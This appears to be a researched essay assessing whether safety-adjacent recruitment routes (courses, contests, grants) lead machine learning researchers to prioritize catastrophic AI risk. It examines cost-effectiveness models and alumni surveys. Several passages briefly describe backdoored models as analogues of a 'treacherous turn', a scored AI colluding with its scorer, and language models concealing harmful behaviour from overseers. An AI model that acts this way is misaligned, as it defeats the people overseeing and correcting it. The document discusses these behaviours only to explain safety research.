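# Whether researchers recruited through safety-adjacent framings come to prioritize catastrophic risk

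## What is a safety-adjacent route, and what would count as coming to prioritize catastrophic risk?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of its researchers work on smaller harms, such as those from a self-driving car that misreads a road sign. Others work on catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation or worse. The extreme case is existential risk, which includes human extinction. Machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, has a much larger research community, with its own conferences and its own sense of which problems are respectable. In the early 2020s, that community generally did not consider extinction a respectable problem.

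Field-builders, the people who try to grow the field of AI safety, have therefore often opened with something other than catastrophic risk. A safety-adjacent framing presents safety work through accepted technical problems or present-day harms, and leaves catastrophic risk out or mentions it late. A candid framing states catastrophic risk at the outset as the reason for the work. Field-builders who use the adjacent framing hope that some researchers who come in through a familiar problem will later work on catastrophic risk because they think it matters.

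Whether researchers recruited this way come to prioritize catastrophic risk is an empirical question, and a fair amount of money and effort depends on the answer. Machine learning researchers vastly outnumber people working on catastrophic risk, so even a modest rate of conversion could matter a lot. If the rate is close to zero, field-builders may be paying for papers that the field would have written anyway, though those papers may still be worth having. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* makes a related argument about institutions, that visible short-term safety benefits can lend legitimacy to long-term work on existential risk and help sustain it. That could be true even if no individual researcher changed their mind.

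### Three respectable problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the technical work into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (steering models toward what people value) and systemic safety (the wider setting in which people use the models, including computer security). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by lead author Dan Hendrycks, and others call empirical research in these areas "ML safety". Three of the problems in these areas show how a safety-adjacent route works.

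Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary. A car's vision system, for example, will encounter stop signs that are tilted, half hidden, lit up on an LED board or held upside down by a traffic officer, and misreading one can kill somebody. An adversary might keep rewriting a malicious program until a malware detector misses it. Most academic work on adversaries has studied a narrower problem, in which the attacker may alter an image only within a small mathematical limit and the model must still label it correctly.

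Hendrycks linked robustness to catastrophe in the fifth post of Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series that he and Thomas Woodside published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose engineers train one AI to score how good an outcome is for people, then set a second, much stronger AI to get the highest score it can. The second AI then acts as an attacker, because it can exploit any case the scorer misjudges to get a high score without a good outcome. If the scorer is robust enough, they reasoned, exploiting its mistakes becomes harder than producing a good outcome. They also listed objections, without endorsing them all: most of the research uses particular small changes to images, not much of it seems to carry over to text, and existing defences greatly reduce general performance. The scorer and the AI it is scoring might also collude, in which case robustness wouldn't help.

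Anomaly detection means identifying inputs unlike those a model has previously received, so that the model can alert a human or fall back on a cautious response. This is harder than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise. Applied to catastrophic risk, anomaly detection would mean spotting a rogue or deceptive AI while people can still act. Hendrycks also recorded the objection that a warning is useless if it comes only once the system is unstoppable.

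A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model, for example by slipping doctored examples into its training data. A face-recognition lock with a trojan might work perfectly except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Safety researchers who worry about catastrophe see trojans as a small-scale model of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well as long as people can correct it and stops once they can't. This analogy might fail too, because most trojans studied so far just make a classifier give the wrong label, and an AI that developed a hidden plan on its own might hide it in a completely different way.

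So each problem has an everyday version and a catastrophic version, with a contestable argument joining them. An oil and gas engineer with no working experience in machine learning took the Center for AI Safety's course and found the argument weak, as explained in a review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. Admitting to some caricature, the engineer was "not convinced that techniques like rotating images" would help to align a future general AI. Woodside, who had helped to create the course, agreed in a reply printed in the review, but added that such techniques can still give insight into what general robustness would take. The engineer also could not see what doctored training data had to do with AI deception. Woodside replied that a planted trigger is "perhaps similar to a treacherous turn". Because that connection is tentative, working on trojans may not be enough to persuade researchers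 to prioritize catastrophic risk. They could spend years on the subject and still have good grounds for thinking that their work has nothing to do with catastrophe.

### A framing chosen on purpose

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (Hendrycks et al., 2021) uses disasters familiar to engineers as motivation: the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the 2010 Flash Crash in which trading systems briefly erased a trillion dollars of stock value, and Chernobyl. The main text touches on AI systems that deceive their overseers or seek power, but never uses the phrase "existential risk". The appendix grades twelve problems by importance on a three-step scale, and all twelve receive the middle or top grade. The bottom grade is for problems whose solution would reduce the risk of catastrophes, the middle grade is for reducing the risk of potential *permanent* catastrophes, and the top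 grade is for reducing the risk of the more plausible of those.

A year later, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that the paper was for academics, and that much of that audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Their post covered many of the same problems and gave the existential motivation for each. It also raised adversarial robustness from the middle grade of importance to the top one. Recruitment was part of their stated case for adversarial robustness and trojans. They listed its usefulness for building the safety community among the reasons to work on adversarial robustness. They wrote that few people associated trojans with safety, which they saw as a chance to steer the topic toward existential risk and to give safety researchers a way to build careers.

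In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* (2022), the organisers applied the same thinking to teaching. They complained that most existing materials assumed readers were more open than average to the idea of existential risk from AI, and argued that anyone trying to bring in more machine learning researchers should not assume this. Their course resembled a normal university course, with lectures, readings and programming assignments, and covered only areas with an empirical component.

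*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) then made the link explicit in an academic format too. It defined an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, and explained how work on robustness, anomaly detection, trojans and nine other problems might reduce that risk. It also proposed an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire on which researchers would explain how a given paper affects existential risk.

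Hendrycks was involved in all of this, so these documents are good evidence of what one circle of field-builders intended and when. They are much weaker evidence about anyone else. A foundation that funded robustness research in the same years may have had different reasons, such as believing that robustness was the most useful thing to fund.

### Courses, grants and conversations

Most programmes fall somewhere between adjacent and candid. Three kinds of route are documented well enough to study.

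Courses tend to mix safety-adjacent framings with explicit discussion of existential risk. Introduction to ML Safety, for example, is less purely adjacent than its rationale might suggest. The announcement listed explaining existential risk among the course's purposes. The first lecture included an overview of possible existential hazards, and the reviewing engineer quoted an opening slide that promised analysis of "risks that could permanently curtail humanity's future". The course then spent a long time on technical material about accident models, robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It covered existential risk fully only in the last section, which closed with an assignment encouraging students to evaluate the arguments for themselves. ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer programme, was the first to try the material. Because anyone who finished the course had heard the explicit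 case for existential risk, what graduates did next is evidence about a mixture of framings.

Grants can be much closer to the adjacent end. A funder pays a professor or doctoral student to work on robustness, and the recipient may never need to read about catastrophe. How adjacent the grant is depends on the call for proposals, what the funder has published about its motives, and what its staff tell recipients in person. Outsiders can usually check the first two.

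Conversations and events cover the whole scale. The *Field Building* page of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists two examples among the organisation's past projects. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences, used the same technical label as the course. The Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence open letter from 2023, explicitly mentions extinction. A private conversation can cover the same range in an hour, starting with the researcher's own work and ending with a direct question about catastrophe.

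### Five things that might change

"Coming to prioritize catastrophic risk" could mean several things, and whether a programme looks like a success can depend on which one its organisers count. Lena, a hypothetical third-year PhD student, builds image classifiers that resist adversarial attacks. One summer she takes a course in ML safety. Afterwards, any of the following might happen.

1. *Relabelling.* Lena describes unchanged research in safety terms. Her next paper has the method and experiments she had already planned, plus a new opening paragraph about AI safety.
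2. *Changed belief.* She used to dismiss the idea of an AI catastrophe, and now tells a survey that she thinks it a serious possibility.
3. *Changed research topic.* She drops image classifiers and starts testing whether language models can conceal harmful behaviour from the people checking them.
4. *Changed job.* After her doctorate she joins the safety team at an AI company, turning down an offer to work on medical imaging.
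5. *Catastrophic risk as the stated main reason.* Asked why she does this work, she answers publicly that she wants to make an AI catastrophe less likely, and that this comes ahead of her other reasons.

Only the fifth item is prioritizing catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense. Lena could arrive at almost any item on the list without the others.

Relabelling takes the least effort, as Hendrycks and Mazeika inadvertently showed. As a worked example, they filled in their questionnaire for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a much-used paper by other researchers on training image classifiers to resist small perturbations. They described the technique as a step toward objectives that a powerful, misaligned AI could not game, though they conceded that the paper's way of measuring perturbations might turn out to be irrelevant to that purpose. Their argument may well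 be right, but it required no change to the original experiments, and it doesn't show why the original researchers did the work. Lena's paper would likewise look the same whether she wrote a similar paragraph out of concern about catastrophic risk or because a grant call rewarded it.

A researcher's beliefs can change without her research topic changing. Lena may be two years from finishing, with a supervisor whose funding is for image classifiers. She may also accept the argument about AI scorers and conclude that robustness was already the right topic, which would give her no reason to switch. Anyone who counted only changes of topic would wrongly conclude that the route had failed to persuade her.

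A researcher's topic and job can also change while her beliefs about catastrophic risk stay the same. Language models have become the centre of the field, and a student may switch to studying their hidden behaviour because that is where the interesting papers and the jobs are. A company's safety team may then hire her for her skill with adversarial attacks without asking what she thinks about extinction.

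A researcher's silence about catastrophic risk is also hard to interpret. The main text of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* doesn't cite existential risk as a reason to work on the problems it lists, yet within a year its lead author was publicly giving that reason for many of the same problems. A search of papers for "existential risk" would have missed him. But we also can't assume that a robustness researcher who has never mentioned catastrophe is secretly worried about it. The usable evidence is what people have publicly said and done, and it will leave some cases undecided.

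Finally, suppose Lena does all five. The course still may not be the reason. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what she did and what she would have done without it, which could be zero if she signed up because she was already worried about AI. A selection effect is a result that comes from who entered a programme rather than from what the programme did.

Another problem with surveys is that people who drifted away from the subject have less reason to answer. Say 100 students finish a course, 40 reply to a follow-up, and 30 of those say they now work on safety. The organisers can truthfully report that 75 per cent of respondents work on safety. Counting everyone who did not reply as a "no" gives the non-response bound, the lowest share of all students consistent with the survey, which here is 30 per cent. If all 60 non-respondents had also gone into safety, the share would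 be 90 per cent. Based on the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere in that range.

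## Why would adjacent work change a researcher's priorities, and how large a change have organisers assumed?

Lena, the hypothetical PhD student, could spend three years making image classifiers harder to fool without changing her opinions about AI. If a safety-adjacent route does change her priorities, the main possible causes are arguments, people, skills, and money or prestige. A good workshop might provide all four in one afternoon, but each can fail at a different step.

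### What might do the persuading

On the simplest account, Lena joins to work on robustness, later hears the case for worrying about catastrophe, and finds it convincing. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes podcasts and other public projects as often a person's first introduction to AI safety concerns. On an adjacent route that introduction comes later, once the researcher knows enough to judge the technical parts. This could make the case more or less convincing, because somebody who has spent a year on adversarial attacks is well placed to see both why a gameable scorer would be dangerous and that rotating images is only distantly related to that danger. A grant recipient may never hear the argument.

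A researcher who becomes convinced that catastrophic risk should be a priority may still not change topics, because her lab, students and reputation may all depend on the old one, a problem called career lock-in. Limited access to models can make this worse. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that for some, work without model access feels less relevant. Some company employees, however, report having little more access than academics do. A professor could therefore accept the argument for working on catastrophic risk but conclude that the useful work is happening in industry, where she doesn't want to go.

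Contact with people who are already worried might change a researcher's priorities more than any argument. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who runs online programmes noted that the post's case stories often depended on a personal connection or on direct encouragement to consider a specific piece of work. Workshops and in-person events were a common setting. That sounds right as a description of how people change jobs, though anyone making the case for this kind of work has a reason to choose stories in which it succeeded.

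Contact can also put people off. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told Transformer that academics used to regard the existential-risk community with the suspicion they would feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". An adjacent framing might avoid that suspicion, or might confirm it later, when the researcher learns what the organisers intended. The two groups may also never meet. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one of their common answers was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

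Skills are a less direct cause of changed priorities. A researcher who can find a planted trigger in a neural network already has some of the tools for finding hidden behaviour that nobody planted, so she could move into that work more easily later. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) reports that contest entrants greatly improved on strong baseline methods, and the organisers hoped the results would inspire more research on hidden behaviour. But having these skills doesn't give her a reason to move, and she could also use them to earn a good living in commercial security without ever thinking about a treacherous turn. The better she gets at working with image classifiers in particular, the more she gives up by leaving them, so that skill can add to career lock-in as easily as it eases a move.

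Money and prestige are the causes most likely to produce visible change, and the hardest to interpret. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) traced how the word "mechanistic" drifted from a narrow technical meaning, which requires a claim about causes, to a loose cultural one that covers all interpretability research. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models under other names, and a separate community with links to AI safety grew up beside them. Some of the older group then adopted the newer group's label. Saphra and Wiegreffe gave practical, slightly wry reasons for this: "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need somebody to fund.

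This is relabelling, or close to it, and it is one reason enthusiasm for a topic is weak evidence of concern. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Some of those applicants are surely worried about AI, but people who come for the money or the excitement have reason to leave when either moves to another field.

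### A formula for the hope

None of this establishes how often such changes happen. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk that set out a plan to grow the field, Daniel Dewey acknowledged that it is really hard to get feedback on whether such work helps, and proposed at least tracking the field's growth. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models that included an explicit number for how far each of its programmes would shift people's research.

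The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a full working year (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, doing adversarial robustness research now. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the formula for one participant, with *t* as the number of years since the programme began:

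QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) d*t*

- *Scientist-equivalence* is the value of an hour of this kind of researcher's time compared with a research scientist's. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. After graduation a PhD student counts as about 0.67, an average over the jobs that might follow.
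- *Ability* compares the participant with the average machine learning researcher, who counts as 1. The modellers gave everyone in the professional programmes a 1.
- *Research labour* is the fraction of a full working year that the person spends on research.
- *Relevance* is the value of an hour on the person's topic compared with an hour on adversarial robustness.
- *Productivity* compares the person's output in that year with their career peak.
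- *Time discount* makes research worth 20 per cent less for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work in a small, growing field has more influence.
- *Probability of staying in AI* covers people who leave the profession.

The benefit of a programme is the participants' total QARYs with it, minus their total without it.

The modellers began with a deliberately simple case in which a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, all average scientists who will work at full productivity for 60 years and never leave AI. Without the programme, all of them would work on topics irrelevant to safety. With it, each has a 1 per cent chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. The expected gain is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 for the group, or 600 per million dollars. This calculation has no time discount. With the 20 per cent discount the modellers used elsewhere, 60 years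 of steady work are worth only about four and a half years of work done today, and the group's gain falls to about 4.5 QARYs.

The hoped-for shift enters the formula through relevance. Adversarial robustness has a relevance of 1 by definition. The modellers gave trojans a 10 and power aversion (getting models not to seek more power than a task needs) a 100. These weights are the Center for AI Safety's judgement about what matters. A researcher who disagreed about trojans could change their weight, and every result involving trojans would change in proportion. The modellers pointed out that two plausible views of relevance could lead to final answers that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

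A QARY measures what people work on, regardless of why they do it. A scientist who works on trojans purely for enjoyment scores ten times as much as an equally good scientist who is deeply worried about extinction and works on image robustness. Someone who becomes so worried that she leaves research for a government job scores nothing from then on. The models therefore estimate changes of research topic, and can't directly estimate how many people come to prioritize catastrophic risk.

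### Two per cent of a contest

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, is the real programme whose arithmetic is easiest to follow. Its website, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), offered $50,000 in prizes and pitched the contest in clearly safety-adjacent terms, describing trojans as a growing concern for the security of machine learning systems.

The modellers assumed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would have been working on relevant trojans research anyway, at relevance 10. The other half would have been working on topics with a relevance of 0.1, a tenth that of adversarial robustness. Average relevance without the contest is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. They assumed that 2 per cent of all this group's research shifts to trojans after the contest, which raises the average to 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10, or about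 5.15. They assumed no shift for engineers, who made up a large share of the entrants.

The change is smaller than "2 per cent" suggests, because half of the redirected research was already going to trojans. The net movement is 1 per cent, equivalent to one researcher in a hundred leaving a low-relevance topic for trojans and staying there while the other 99 carry on as before. The modellers noted that the average would be the same if everyone changed their research very slightly. The formula can't distinguish these two cases, which have completely different implications for whether people's priorities change.

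The other programmes work in much the same way, and the modellers assumed a lasting rise in relevance of about 0.05 to 0.1. The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was an evening event. The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, held at the same conference, gave out about $100,000 in awards, some of them for papers with an appendix analysing existential risk. The modellers thought the awards had plausibly nudged later research in a useful direction. Perhaps they did, since writing such an appendix requires thinking about existential risk, though some appendices may only have relabelled existing work.

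The table compares the results with those for ML Safety Scholars, the 2022 summer course, which come from the companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The last row is a comparison case from both analyses, in which a funder pays a very good scientist to study trojans for a year. The final column follows from the modellers' descriptions of where each benefit arises.

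| Programme | Cost | Estimated QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | What remains if later research topics do not shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | Nothing |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | Close to nothing |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | Work done during the contest |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | Any gain from more students becoming researchers |
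| One scientist paid for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | All 84 |

By these estimates, a dollar spent on the social did about 1,500 times as much good as a dollar spent on the course. This was partly because the social cost only about $15 a head and many of the people there were professors, each counted as ten scientists. They could also begin more relevant research the following week, while undergraduates on the course were years away from doing any. Adjustments for productivity, leaving AI and the time discount cut the course's estimate by about 98 per cent, from 340 QARYs to 6.4. The modellers also attributed part of the low score to the relatively small change they assumed in students' later research topics. The 6.4 is a forecast based on such assumptions, separate from evidence of what the graduates actually did.

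### Where the shift came from

The modellers estimated these shifts rather than measuring them. They asked people with direct experience of the programmes what topics they believed participants pursued and how the programme might have changed this, then adjusted the answers to be consistent with one another. In a footnote they called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. They described most of the other inputs as second-hand figures that followed "a short moment of thought". They deserve credit for this candour and for publishing the code, which let readers find out what the numbers meant.

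One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum ran the modellers' code for the social and found that, in the model, the event raised the average attendee's relevance from 0.206 to 0.2574. This increase of about 25 per cent seemed surprising for a social. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee, and their count was a rough estimate. The reader calculated that there were about 310 attendees and that each produced roughly half a QARY on average, equivalent to six months of a scientist's work on adversarial robustness.

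Those figures roughly reproduce the published total. Weighted by job, the 310 attendees count as about 680 scientists. Multiplying 680 by the rise of 0.0514 and by 60 years gives about 2,100 QARYs, which matches the modellers' figure before discounting. Replacing the 60 years with the discounted four and a half gives a little under 160, close to the final 150. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the rise of 0.0514.

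The reader traced that rise to a single line of code, which amounts to (0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 400. The reader guessed that the line meant 103 people each gaining 0.2, asked where the number came from, and pointed out that the code divided by 400 attendees when the model expected only about 312. Another interpretation fits better with how the modelling team described its method elsewhere. Under that interpretation, out of 400 people, an expected 0.2 move to a topic of relevance 3 and another 0.2 move to a topic of relevance 100. If that is right, 97 per cent of the assumed rise comes from a one-in-five chance that one attendee takes up research of the most valuable kind.

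This makes the assumption much less extravagant than "25 per cent" sounds, since the percentage is large mainly because the starting point is so low. It also makes the assumption nearly impossible to check. Even if it were exactly right, someone who tracked down every attendee five years later would have a four-in-five chance of finding nobody who had made the big move.

The relevance scale is the reason a fifth of a person matters so much. On the modellers' figures, one average scientist who moves permanently from an irrelevant topic to power aversion is worth up to about 450 QARYs, more than the entire workshop. Others have used very different exchange rates. Sam Holton, comparing the QARY with a similar unit in an estimate for AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, supposed that a new safety researcher would contribute ten such units. At that rate, the one-evening social would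 have had to produce fifteen new researchers.

On the forum LessWrong, another reader asked how the team had estimated the number of "conversions" at the social and the workshop. The team described the practitioner estimates, said that in future it would want to survey participants before and after, and accepted that better methods might well produce different values. But it argued that the ranking of the programmes did not depend much on conversions, because the assumed effects on relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average seniority of participants by about seven.

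The reader was rightly unsatisfied. The ranking stays the same if every programme's conversion rate changes by the same amount, but it would change if workshops really produced a hundred times as many conversions as socials, or the reverse. The factor of two was one of the practitioners' guesses, so it can't show that the guesses don't matter. The reader added that a method for turning intuitions into decisions might suit the people who have the intuitions, but is not much use to anyone else.

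### If nobody shifts

If the assumed shift is set to zero, almost all of the estimated benefit disappears. In the simple case, the 1 per cent chance becomes 0, which removes all 60 QARYs. The social's estimated benefit falls from 150 QARYs to 0, because all of it came from what people would do afterwards. The workshop's falls from 360 to about 0, because the modellers did not expect its entrants to work on significantly more relevant topics while preparing their papers.

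Without a lasting shift in priorities, the Trojan Detection Challenge would still have some value, because entrants had to work on trojans. During the contest, the relevance of their research rises from an average of 5.05 to 10, so a full-time week by an average scientist adds about 0.1 QARYs. The lasting shift adds about 0.1 QARYs for each year that follows, or roughly 0.44 over a discounted career, which is about as much as four and a half full-time weeks on the contest. The modellers described the period of direct work as very short, so without the shift most of the 26 QARYs would probably disappear.

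Paying a scientist directly does not require a lasting change in anyone's priorities. The 84 QARYs come from one year of work by somebody ten times as able as average, on a topic worth ten times as much as robustness, minus a little for the time discount and productivity. One reader found ability set to 1 throughout the published parameter files and asked where the tenfold figure came from. With an ability of 1, the 84 would be about 8. If no researcher's priorities ever shift, paying a scientist directly, the most expensive option in the table, goes from looking like poor value next to the social to being clearly the best.

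That comparison assumes that the paid scientist produces no further benefit once the funding ends. The modellers assumed the same of a PhD student funded to study trojans for five years at a cost of $250,000, and estimated the benefit at 8.7 QARYs. So in these models, someone who enters a contest keeps a slightly different research portfolio for the rest of their career, while someone who spends an entire doctorate on the same subject drops it at graduation. This may have been a deliberately simple baseline, but the two assumptions are hard to reconcile. If the student kept working on trojans after graduating, the benefit would rise roughly tenfold on the modellers' own figures for ability, job prospects and discounting.

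## What became of students who took ML-safety courses?

The Center for AI Safety taught ML safety first through ML Safety Scholars, the 2022 summer programme that did poorly in its cost-effectiveness models, and then through stand-alone runs of Introduction to ML Safety. It does not appear to have published where the students of either ended up, though it did publish a survey of the 63 people who finished the summer programme, taken at its end. BlueDot Impact and MATS, which are open about the risks that motivate them, have followed their students for longer and reported much more impressive numbers, but they take some arithmetic to interpret.

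### The summer of 2022

*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that more than 450 people applied to ML Safety Scholars and that the organisers admitted just over 100, most of them undergraduates. The ten-week online programme had two weeks of general machine learning, three of deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind current AI), three of Introduction to ML Safety, and an optional final project. The deep learning material took longer than planned. Woodside, who managed the programme and wrote the retrospective, estimated that students spent about two weeks on the safety material instead of three, so they spent most of their time on general machine learning and deep learning.

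Forty-one students dropped out. Thirteen cited personal, family or health reasons, twelve wanted to spend their time on other things, eight found the material harder or slower than they had expected, and eight had plagiarised. Some students fell into more than one group. Nobody is recorded as leaving because they rejected the case for AI safety, though some of the twelve who wanted to spend their time on other things could have. Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Students who had already completed a reading course on AI risk were not significantly more or less likely to drop out than those who hadn't.

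Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, one said it now seemed less important, and 18 reported neither. All 63 answered the survey, which is very rare in this field, because they had to complete it to collect the last of their stipend. The stipend totalled $4,500 for those who did the final project. The survey was anonymous, and students confirmed on a separate form that they had completed it, so nobody's stipend depended on what they wrote.

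The result is limited because the 41 students who left did not take the survey. If the programme changed none of their minds, 44 of about 104 students came to think AI safety more important, which is 42 per cent rather than 70. Woodside asked the dropouts for feedback and found it fairly similar to everyone else's, but he gave no figures for whether their opinion of AI safety had changed.

The question also asked graduates to remember what they used to think and to say whether the course caused the change. People are not very good at this, and someone who has just spent ten weeks on a subject has an obvious reason to think it matters. "AI safety" is also broader than catastrophic risk, so a graduate who had become more worried about self-driving cars could truthfully have given the same answer as one who had become worried about extinction. On the five outcome levels, the survey is evidence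 of changed belief, but only weak evidence of changed belief about catastrophe.

### Who the students already were

An adjacent framing is meant for people who would be put off by talk of existential risk, but ML Safety Scholars had very few such students. The organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and through an online effective altruism course and local effective altruism groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI a leading existential risk. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, the original announcement, invited undergraduates who were already interested in doing empirical AI safety research.

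As a result, 90 per cent of the graduates already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29 per cent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals (a reading course on the risks of advanced AI) or something similar. About six of the 63 graduates were new to these ideas. Even if all six were among the 44 who came to think AI safety more important, the other 38 had encountered the ideas before.

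Woodside does not report the answers of those six people separately, though they would be the most interesting in the survey. He checked whether gender, year of study or region predicted which graduates had come to think AI safety more important, and found no significant link. He did not report the same check for earlier contact with the subject, but with only six people it would not have told him much.

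The course also addressed existential risk directly. Students had weekly conceptual readings, including *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who also spoke to them. Woodside thought these readings were important because the online machine learning courses did not cover this material. He later wrote that he should have included more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace. A graduate who became more concerned may have been persuaded by a programming assignment on trojans, by Carlsmith, or by the other students, and the survey can't separate these influences.

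This makes ML Safety Scholars a weak test of adjacent framing. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that people already interested in AI safety usually stay interested after studying it in some technical detail. That wasn't guaranteed, since the engineer who reviewed Introduction to ML Safety came away unconvinced by parts of it. Some graduates also became less keen to do safety research. Woodside didn't consider this a failure, because many students were using the ten-week summer program to find out whether the work suited them. A student could come to think the problem more important and still decide not to work on it.

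### The follow-ups

Woodside wrote that "the real test of our program" would come from asking students later what they were doing and whether the course had helped, which he planned to do in spring 2023. The Center for AI Safety does not appear to have published any such survey. By July 2023 the organisation had discontinued ML Safety Scholars, according to its paper *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which cites no follow-up data from the programme.

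A survey in spring 2023 would have been too early to show what careers most course graduates chose. Half of them were in their first or second year of university in autumn 2022, and only about 15 per cent had finished their degrees, so most could have reported only plans, internships or student projects. Nearly all of them should have finished university by now, and someone could still trace them because the retrospective linked to a public list of names and final projects.

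There is less evidence about Introduction to ML Safety on its own. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety offered it as an eight-week online course taking at least five hours a week, with a $500 stipend on completion. At the end of that year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that two online cohorts had "onboarded" about 100 students, researchers and industry engineers to AI safety. It did not report what any of them did next, and "onboarded" may mean only that they took the course. It did give survey results for other projects in the same newsletter. For example, 70 per cent of the labs that responded about its free computing cluster said they could not have done their research at its current scale without the cluster. A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported 240 participants in a newer course based on its textbook, again without career outcomes.

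Without these results, we can't tell from either course whether graduates went on to prioritize catastrophic risk. The missing results don't show that the students lost interest, because following people up is tedious and organisations often stop doing it once a programme ends.

Even a good follow-up of the 2023 cohorts might have revealed little about the less receptive researchers whom the organisers said in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* that they hoped to reach. The Center for AI Safety advertised the spring 2023 run on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety*, which was addressed to people with machine learning backgrounds who wanted research careers in AI safety. People who answered it had probably already heard the case for existential risk that the syllabus left to the end.

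### BlueDot: 105 more people, about 20 of them attributed to the course

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI risk. Its 2022 course was about alignment, and one of the course's stated aims was to motivate people to work in the field, so participants knew its purpose when they applied. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. Using application forms and CVs, its staff judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, using LinkedIn profiles, personal websites, blogs and a January 2024 survey, they counted 123 (36 per cent of the 342) who were working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

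The staff then reviewed those 105 people's applications. Eighty-five had already said that they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had either intended to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot Impact believed that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. For the 85, it argued only that the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do better in them.

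The organisation that ran the course credits it with at most about a fifth of the increase. This estimate is much more careful than reporting only the 123, and it shows how large a selection effect can be, since most of the people who ended up in AI safety were already heading there when they applied. At about £440 per student, the course cost roughly £150,000, or about £7,500 for each of the 20, which may well be good value.

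The 20 are also the closest thing in any of these sources to the conversions that field-builders hope for. BlueDot Impact did not say how many applicants started out with no plans to work on safety, so the share of them who changed course is unknown. If everyone already in the field stayed there, at most 239 of the 342 had no such plans, because 18 were already working on safety and another 85 had said they wanted to. Twenty out of 239 is about 8 per cent, and the true rate would be higher if fewer applicants had started out without such plans. Still, all of them had applied to a course about alignment, which researchers suspicious of the whole subject tend not to do.

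The count itself has weaknesses. The staff who ran the course also decided who was doing "AI safety-motivated work", and a LinkedIn page does not always show why someone took a job. The 342 may include people who hardly took part, since BlueDot did not reliably track attendance or reading in 2022. Including them would make the course look less effective than it was for those who did take part. But some of the 123 may also have moved into safety work with very little help from the course.

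### MATS and the people who did not answer

Like BlueDot, the mentoring programme MATS is open about its purpose. Its recruitment post for summer 2026 gives its focus as "reducing risks from unaligned AI". In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), and another 29 per cent said they were doing alignment research independently, making 78 per cent in all.

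The 54 per cent who did not reply matter a great deal here. The non-response bound counts all of them as a "no":

1. If 72 people are 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 did not reply.
2. Seventy-eight per cent of 72 is 56 people in alignment work.
3. If none of the 85 were in alignment work, the share is 56 ÷ 157, or about 36 per cent.
4. If all 85 were, the share is (56 + 85) ÷ 157, or about 90 per cent.

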